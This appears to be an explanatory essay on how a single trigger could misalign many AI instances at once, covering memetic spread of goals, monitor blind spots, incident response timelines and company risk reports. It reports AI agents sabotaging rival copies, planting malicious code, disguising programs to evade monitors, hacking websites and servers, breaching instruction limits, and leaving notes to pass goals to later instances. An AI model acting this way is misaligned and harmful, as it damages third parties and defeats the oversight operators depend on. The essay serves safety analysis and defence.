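| Push down this company's share price | The same company for all | Yes |

Self-preservation could belong in either of the middle rows. An instance might take "myself" to mean its own conversation, the weights it runs on, or the character those weights produce. It is unclear which meaning a model would adopt, and this could depend on how the trigger is worded.

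Agents with different goals can still take the same action. The July agents were each trying to pass their own test, but one company's servers seemed to hold something useful to all of them. That was partly luck, since their tests came from the same set. A thousand email assistants working for unrelated people have much less reason to attack the same target.

Copies may also fight over something they share. In each run of another Anthropic experiment, researchers put three instances of one Claude model on separate machines and told each to convert the same piece of server software to a different programming language. The instances had four hours, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model and based it on behaviour they had seen in real use.

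All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing programs. Some planted malicious code made to look like another instance's work. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

How the fights ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one instance won by force, locking the others out, or the fight was never settled. But even with the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one instance won by force in some runs and later reversed what it had done.

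The researchers created this conflict by giving the instances incompatible jobs, so the experiment is poor evidence that instances sharing a misaligned goal would fail to cooperate. It is good evidence that identical weights alone do not make instances cooperate, and that trying to finish an assigned job can be enough to turn them against one another. Instances working for different customers will often have conflicting jobs in ordinary use.

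In several runs, Mythos 5 instances reached a truce by agreeing to hold a contest between their programs. The losers accepted the result and gave up the language that their instructions required. This is a concern because instances that can set aside their instructions to make peace could perhaps also make peace to pursue a misaligned goal. However, the instances needed time to reach a truce. They also needed a way to exchange messages, and used notes left in the shared code. Most of the Opus 4.8 and Mythos runs settled within two hours, but that is still far longer than a misaligned stance that lasts ten minutes.

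### Mallen's argument that ambitious goals spread themselves

A brief failure would matter much more if the misaligned instances could pass their goals on to later ones. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen argued that some goals are especially likely to spread this way. An instance with a long-term goal that requires influence will not be around to achieve it, so it has a reason to leave behind something that gives later instances the same goal. An instance that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason. Ambitious goals could therefore become more common in a model's long-term memory, even if few instances held them at first.

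Mallen gives the example of an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Most of the time it only replaces meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note in its memory that makes later instances care more about AI welfare. This concern might eventually grow so strong that the AI secretly tries to take power over the company, for instance by tampering with the training data of future models.

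Affecting many instances at once strengthens this argument because it provides many attempts. Suppose a trigger makes 5,000 instances misaligned for ten minutes, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving a note that passes on its goal. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Writing a note takes seconds, so ten minutes is long enough. In this version of the argument, the number of instances doesn't have to make up for a lack of persistence, because it makes the goal more likely to persist.

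Mallen called the risk speculative because there were no clear examples at the time, and it was uncertain whether such goals would spread through stored text, shared workspaces or further training on recent events. Since then, text has passed goals between instances on the July message board and in the *Mind Viruses* experiments, but neither case involved an ambitious goal prevailing because it was ambitious.

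The argument is also limited to goals that later instances can serve. An instance whose goal is to keep its own conversation running gains little from recruiting a successor whose goal is to keep a different one running.

Another reply is that whatever is copied most often will spread, so an instruction to wait may be a disadvantage. A note with the instruction "pass this on now" can go through many rounds of copying in the time that a note with the instruction to wait six months goes through one. The chains in *Mind Viruses* fit this reply fairly well, since some kept spreading after their original goal was lost.

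A further reason for doubt is that training selects among behaviours much more intensively than the copying of notes does. If training has not produced a model that seeks power, the weaker selection after release is unlikely to do so. Notes are more likely to spread faults that training already tends to produce, such as cheating on tests. However, a developer could not rely on this argument if it worked hard to suppress power-seeking in training and then ignored the model's memory.

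A difference between training and deployment also supports Mallen's view. When a training episode ends, its results usually disappear. An agent deployed on a long project leaves work that later instances will continue, so it would much more naturally consider the goals those instances will have. Ambitious assignments, such as making progress on a research problem over several months, could encourage this further.

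The final obstacle is the next instance to open the note. Its weights give it its ordinary character at the start, and it may treat the note as an attack, as Sonnet 4.6 did in *Mind Viruses*. With models like that, most of the 5,000 instances might each have a chance of success far below one in 1,000, and their attempts would tend to fail together because every reader has the same resistance. If each chance were one in a million, the probability of at least one success would be only about 0.5%.

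Mallen's argument therefore gives good reason to expect occasional attempts at recruitment by the models of 2026, but only weak reason to expect a lasting takeover of a model's memory. A human attacker does not have to wait for an instance to become ambitious. The attacker can use the same email that compromises the assistants to tell them to save its instructions in their memory, perhaps disguised as a user's preference.

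## Noticing and stopping a failure that hits many instances at once

The last of the five links is the time before someone stops the failure. In most of the known cases, the operator spent most of that time unaware that anything was wrong or unsure what it was seeing. A trigger that misaligns thousands of instances gives the operator as many chances to notice, but OpenAI still took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

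### More instances, more chances to be caught

Suppose a monitor (a program, often itself a language model, that checks what instances do and flags suspicious cases) has a chance d of catching each misaligned instance. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching at least one of K instances is

1 − (1 − d)^K.

Even if a monitor has only a 0.1% chance of catching any one misaligned instance, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one out of 1,000 and a 99% chance with 5,000, assuming each detection is independent. Real monitors can pick out very rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports dishonesty about forbidden workarounds in fewer than two completions per million.

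Anthropic also considers a model that attacks with the same small probability at each of many good opportunities. Even if that probability is ideal for producing exactly one attack, exactly one will occur only about 37% of the time. Otherwise there will be none or several, and several attacks give the monitors several chances to catch one. This argument assumes that the decisions to attack are roughly independent, but a shared trigger would make that false. Many attacks would then happen together, so catching the first would not leave time to prevent the rest.

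Staff also have to recognise that an alarm is real. Suppose the monitor watches a million email assistants and wrongly flags one in 10,000 each day, producing about 100 false alarms with a standard deviation of 10. If a trigger misaligns 5,000 assistants and d is 0.1%, staff receive about five real alarms among the 100 false ones, and the total is within normal daily variation. If d is 1%, there are about 50 extra alarms, five standard deviations above normal, and somebody will probably investigate. Grouping alarms by what the instances had read would help more than counting them, because five alarms that trace back to one email are much more suspicious than five unrelated ones.

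### Monitors with the same blind spots

The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that catches are independent. A monitor that overlooks one assistant obeying a malicious email will probably overlook the next one for the same reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the monitor is blind to this whole kind of misbehaviour. The chance of at least one catch is then

0.7 × [1 − (1 − d)^K],

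which stays below 70% however many instances misbehave.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share their mistakes. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. A measure of similarity should therefore count only the agreement beyond chance:

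similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agreed in this sense on 91% of the questions, they would score 0.5. The team's own measure, CAPA, also takes into account which wrong answers the models tend to choose and how confident they are.

Nine models then judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in their larger comparison.

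These experiments used exam questions. A judge that overrates a similar model's science answers may still notice when that model deletes someone's files. The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues is closer to monitoring, and in it a single sentence misled Claude judges about most transcripts. If a monitor has to read the trigger, the trigger can make it misaligned too, and if it runs on the same weights as the assistants, it is most likely to fail when they do. Anthropic's automatic reviewer of code changes ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model whose changes it checked, although people also reviewed most of the important code.

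Using another company's model for monitoring should help somewhat. Software that never interprets the text is safer still, because what the text says cannot influence it. All the alerts that led OpenAI's responders to the agents in June and July 2026 came from ordinary security and reliability tools, which detected a scan of the network, a service outage and unusual use of credentials. But such tools would not detect thousands of assistants giving bad advice.

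Sometimes nobody is monitoring at all, which makes d zero, and no number of instances can make up for that. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI blogger thezvi (2026), describes a larger lapse, in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

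### Eleven days to an alert, five and a half hours to act

The known cases differ widely in how long the failure lasted. All times in the table run from the start of the failure.

| Case | Until the operator noticed | Until it stopped the failure |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty file (2024) | under 78 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Grok's extremist replies (July 2025) | by the next morning | 16 hours |
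| Sycophantic GPT-4o (April 2025) | within 3 days | about 4 days |
| Malicious text in Amazon Q (July 2025) | at most 6 days | 7 days |
| OpenAI agents' first message board (2026) | 14 days | 54 days |
| OpenAI agents' second message board (2026) | 11 days | 11 days |

Responses were fastest when the public could see the damage. People complained immediately about crashed computers and praise for Hitler, but the agents' boards were on an internal service that few people had reason to read.

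OpenAI noticed activity on the first board but had difficulty understanding it. Around 26 May, two weeks after the first post, an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service as an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company took the service offline only on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded it.

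The second board existed for about 260 hours before the alert of 19 July. Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later, so about 98% of the delay came before the alert. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

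The agents had worked much faster. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when staff had in effect required proof of danger before stopping anything.

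OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That warning would probably have been early enough to prevent the attack. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident in detail, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitors would detect an unfamiliar kind of failure.

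Even an hour's delay is too long to prevent some harms. If most assistants read a malicious email within an hour of its arrival, most of the 2,500 that obey will have deleted their users' documents before anyone decides to pause them. Anthropic accepts that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible actions. Those actions need a check before they happen. OpenAI's coding agent has one, a mode in which a second model reviews requests for extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested from the July incident. The check slows the agent down, and because the reviewer is also a language model, it may miss the same problems the agent does.

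### Removing the text and stopping the instances

The quickest response is to remove the trigger from the instances' contexts. An operator that put the text there can delete it within minutes once it knows which lines are responsible, as xAI eventually did with Grok. If the trigger is in an emailed newsletter, the operator can't delete it from other people's mail servers, but its software can drop the message before any assistant reads it. A narrow filter takes little work and rarely blocks anything else, but it may miss variants. Broadening the filter catches more of them but also hides some legitimate mail.

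Other instances may copy from a text before the operator removes it. In 2026 an OpenAI model found a faster way to train a small language model in a public contest. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, but it got around its restrictions and published the method on the contest's GitHub page. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the post was open only briefly, yet several contestants had already adopted the method. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the post. Another company was testing Claude on the contest. This text was useful and harmless, but a trigger could pass between two companies' models in the same way.

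If nobody can identify the trigger, the operator can pause the instances or return to an earlier version. A pause works for all three routes and whatever the cause. It also takes the service away from everyone, including the great majority whose assistants are behaving normally. If q is the probability that the alarm is real, a pause is worthwhile when

q × harm prevented > cost of the pause.

If an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, a pause is therefore justified when it would do less than a tenth of the harm it might prevent. Pausing an internal test does little harm, so the decision of 27 June is hard to defend even without hindsight. Pausing a product that millions of people rely on is far more disruptive, and its managers will be tempted to wait until they are certain. They could reduce the disruption by withdrawing only the riskiest abilities, for instance by letting email assistants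 read and draft messages but not send or delete them.

Stopping every copy can also take longer than expected. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything running on the research model's family had been shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version with a small amount of traffic.

Responders then have to clean up what the instances left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The company also began rebuilding the compromised computer cluster. This clean-up was thorough, but it covered one company's own machines, and a trigger saved in the memory files of millions of personal agents would be much harder to clear. The operator could restore each file to a version from before the trigger arrived, but the agent would lose everything useful it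 had recorded since.

Cleaning most of the files may achieve very little. In the epidemic example where the share of infected agents settled at 75%, cleaning nine out of ten infected agents would reduce that share to 7.5%, but it would climb back to 67.5% after about 15 more rounds of meetings. Blocking the trigger before the cleaning starts would prevent this rebound.

Retraining is the slowest response, but the only one that changes how the model itself responds to the text. OpenAI took most of these steps with the long-running model that had posted to GitHub. It paused internal access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run, because a series of steps can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards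 caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The new monitor evidently did not cover the ExploitGym runs. Tests built from past incidents have a similar limit, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail scenario.

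### Precautions and what they cost

A company can introduce shared text in stages, as CrowdStrike has promised to do with its data files. Suppose a faulty system prompt goes first to 1% of the million email assistants. If it misaligns 5% of the instances that receive it, 500 will be misaligned at a time instead of 50,000. A monitor that catches 0.1% of misaligned instances has a 39% chance of catching at least one of those 500. But if new instances replace the assistants every ten minutes, about 3,000 misaligned instances will have run within an hour, which raises the chance to 95%.

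Staging delays every change, including urgent fixes, and it protects only against text that the operator supplies. It also finds only the faults that somebody measures. For example, OpenAI first tested the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small group of users, and the results looked good.

Separate memory stores help against triggers that agents pass on, since an agent that cannot write where others read has one less way to reach them, but they also stop agents from building on one another's work. After the July incident, OpenAI removed the service that had hosted the message boards from its sandboxes, even though it also had a legitimate use in supplying agents with software packages. Separate stores do not stop a trigger that reaches each agent directly, such as a newsletter that arrives in every inbox.

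Running several models helps with all three routes. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of being susceptible to a trigger, the chance that both are susceptible is 0.01%, while the chance that at least one is rises to about 2%. Because models share many mistakes, the true chance of a total failure is probably well above 0.01%. The company also has to test and maintain both models.

Warnings in the system prompt are the easiest precaution to add. One unrefined paragraph stopped every action trigger in the *Mind Viruses* experiments, and OpenAI's production prompt and software greatly reduced break-ins on ExploitGym. A warning takes up a little of each context and may make agents too suspicious of ordinary requests. It works best against kinds of triggers that people already know how to describe. It is also a shared input, so a badly worded warning would reach every instance.

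### Triggers that nobody has written yet

Testers can only try texts that already exist or that they can imagine. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another did not exist before May 2026, so no test contained them. The next trigger might be a news story about something that has not happened yet, or an ordinary instruction that causes trouble only when combined with a tool released next year.

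Anthropic acknowledges in its Mythos report that an alignment assessment generally cannot cover every situation a model may meet in use. It believes that testing on records of real internal work reduces the risk considerably, and that the remaining risk comes mainly from new kinds of use. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company also added a 24-hour alignment review before using the model more widely as an internal agent. Such a review can catch faults that common inputs trigger, but one day's work is unlikely to include an input that arises once in several months. A later model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a security test. Anthropic considers that episode more serious than the forms of the same behaviour described in its earlier published assessments.

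Part of the difficulty is one of scale, because a test may use a thousand prompts and a product may receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate what the larger number will bring. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it usually doesn't. This is the same quantity as uptake, measured for one prompt at a time. Let p(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they expect

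−ln p(n) = C / n^k,

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The following invented example shows what the formula implies.

| How rare the prompt is | Chance that an instance reading it misbehaves |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (from the test) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (from the test) | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |
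| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 26% |

In this example, the developer has seen no prompt that causes misbehavior much more than 1% of the time, but should expect 100,000 prompts to include one that causes it 13% of the time. If 10,000 instances read that prompt, about 1,300 will misbehave.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value for 86% of their misuse cases. The method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are a concern because they give false reassurance. The researchers also tested whether system prompts for different jobs and personalities would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to two-option questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such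 an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. They note that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. It can therefore forecast rare versions of familiar inputs, such as an unusually persuasive phishing email, but it has nothing to extrapolate from when the input is of a new kind. A message board full of requests from other agents was a new kind of input, not a rare version of an ExploitGym task. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses, and they suggest updating the forecasts with real inputs during deployment. This should help with gradual changes, but the update would probably come too late for a text that most instances read within an hour.

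### What the companies' risk reports cover

Anthropic's Mythos report briefly discusses misalignment that spreads from one instance to others. An instance that comes across something that misaligns it might try to spread its new goal, but its main channels, such as shared code and internal messages, consist of text that automated monitors or employees see. Anthropic therefore thinks a person would probably come across any large piece of misaligning information that reached "hundreds of instances over a few days". It also expects an early attempt to fail or be easy to detect, which would expose the problem before it did harm. It considers spread over the open internet harder to monitor, but judged the risk low because few outside customers could use the model.

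This argument applies only to deployments with safeguards like Anthropic's own, so OpenAI's July message board does not refute it, but it does show how much depends on those safeguards. The argument is also weaker for a trigger that many instances read directly. By Anthropic's account, the constraints on spread limit the risk from attacks that take days or do recoverable damage. A broadcast email can reach many instances without taking days or requiring them to message each other. The point about limited access also would not apply to a widely used product.

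Alex Mallen reviewed the companies' published assessments for Redwood Research in May 2026. He thought Anthropic's analysis was largely good, and agreed that Mythos Preview was not yet capable enough at stealthy long-term planning to spread misalignment without somebody noticing fairly quickly. But the later sections of Anthropic's report, including the overall assessment, did not mention the spread of misalignment. The reports on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not discuss it at all. Meta did better than the other three companies at combining its evidence into an overall judgement about loss of control.

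Mallen also doubts two arguments that companies might use once models become more capable. The first is that earlier deployments had no such problem, but that record is weaker evidence about each new model as capabilities grow. The second is that misaligned instances would not happen to start spreading their goals just when they could succeed unnoticed. Mallen replies that instances without a good opportunity may not try, so attempts would be concentrated where they are most likely to succeed. He asked Anthropic to treat spread between instances as a separate path to harm and to consider whether a model's motives stay the same throughout a deployment.

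Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi's summary, the report separates misalignment that appears across many inputs from misalignment that depends on context, which testing could plausibly miss. Anthropic expects little harm from unknown severe cases of the second kind, but it is more confident that no unknown severe cases of the first kind exist. thezvi finds the supporting arguments weak and objects that the context might be one in which the model has a lot to gain. Misalignment set off by a shared trigger is a clear example of the second kind, and the harm depends heavily on how many instances are in that context at once. Anthropic's list of specific pathways to harm grew from six to eight between the two reports, but neither addition concerns misalignment spreading between instances or a trigger that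 makes many of them misaligned at once.
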